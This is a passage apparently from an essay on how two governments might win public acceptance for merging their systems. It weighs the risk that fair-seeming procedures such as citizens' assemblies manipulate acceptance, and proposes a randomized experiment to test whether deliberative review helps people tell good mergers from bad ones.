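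Two governments could use these methods to sell a bad merger. They could negotiate in secret, hold an assembly on minor questions, follow its advice, explain their reasons courteously and let everyone vote on a single text. Each step might raise acceptance without bringing the merged system's goals any closer to what the two peoples wanted. The psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that people's attachment to fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation. If the merger were permanent, people who discovered the manipulation afterward could not undo the merger.

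If Esaiasson and colleagues are right that results matter much more than procedures, this danger is smaller than it looks, since people who dislike a merger will resist it however well their government consults them. But this holds only if people know how the merger will affect them. Voters who cannot inspect the system may have little to judge except the procedure, so a well-run assembly could persuade them to accept a merger even when they have little evidence that it is good for them.

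Acceptance still matters, because a good merger could fail if large minorities sabotaged it, and a vote that calmed them might prevent a war. But negotiators would need to know whether a procedure helps people tell a good merger from a bad one. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both the merger and the procedure. Some participants would consider the governments' text from the two-country example and others the citizens' text, with or without an assembly's review. If the review raised acceptance of the citizens' text from 50 to 70 per cent and of the governments' text from 40 to 60, it would only have made people more agreeable. If it raised acceptance of the citizens' text to 70 but lowered acceptance of the governments' text to 20, people would have learned something from it.
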